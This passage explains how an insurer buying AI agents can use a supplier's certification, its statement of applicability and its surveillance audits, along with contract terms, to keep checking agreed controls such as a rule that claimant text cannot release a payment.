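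Suppose two suppliers offer the insurer equally good agents, but only one has a certificate with the agent in scope. The insurer asks both for a rule that text from a claimant can't release a payment. The certified supplier can record the rule, with a reason, in its statement of applicability, and the next surveillance audit can include it. If the other supplier agrees to the rule, the insurer would have to find its own way to check a year later that the rule still exists.

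The insurer's contract could require the supplier to keep the agent in scope, list the agreed controls by name, provide each new version of the statement of applicability and report any audit finding that concerns the agent. The supplier's auditor would then have specific promises to check, and the insurer would find out if the supplier dropped one.
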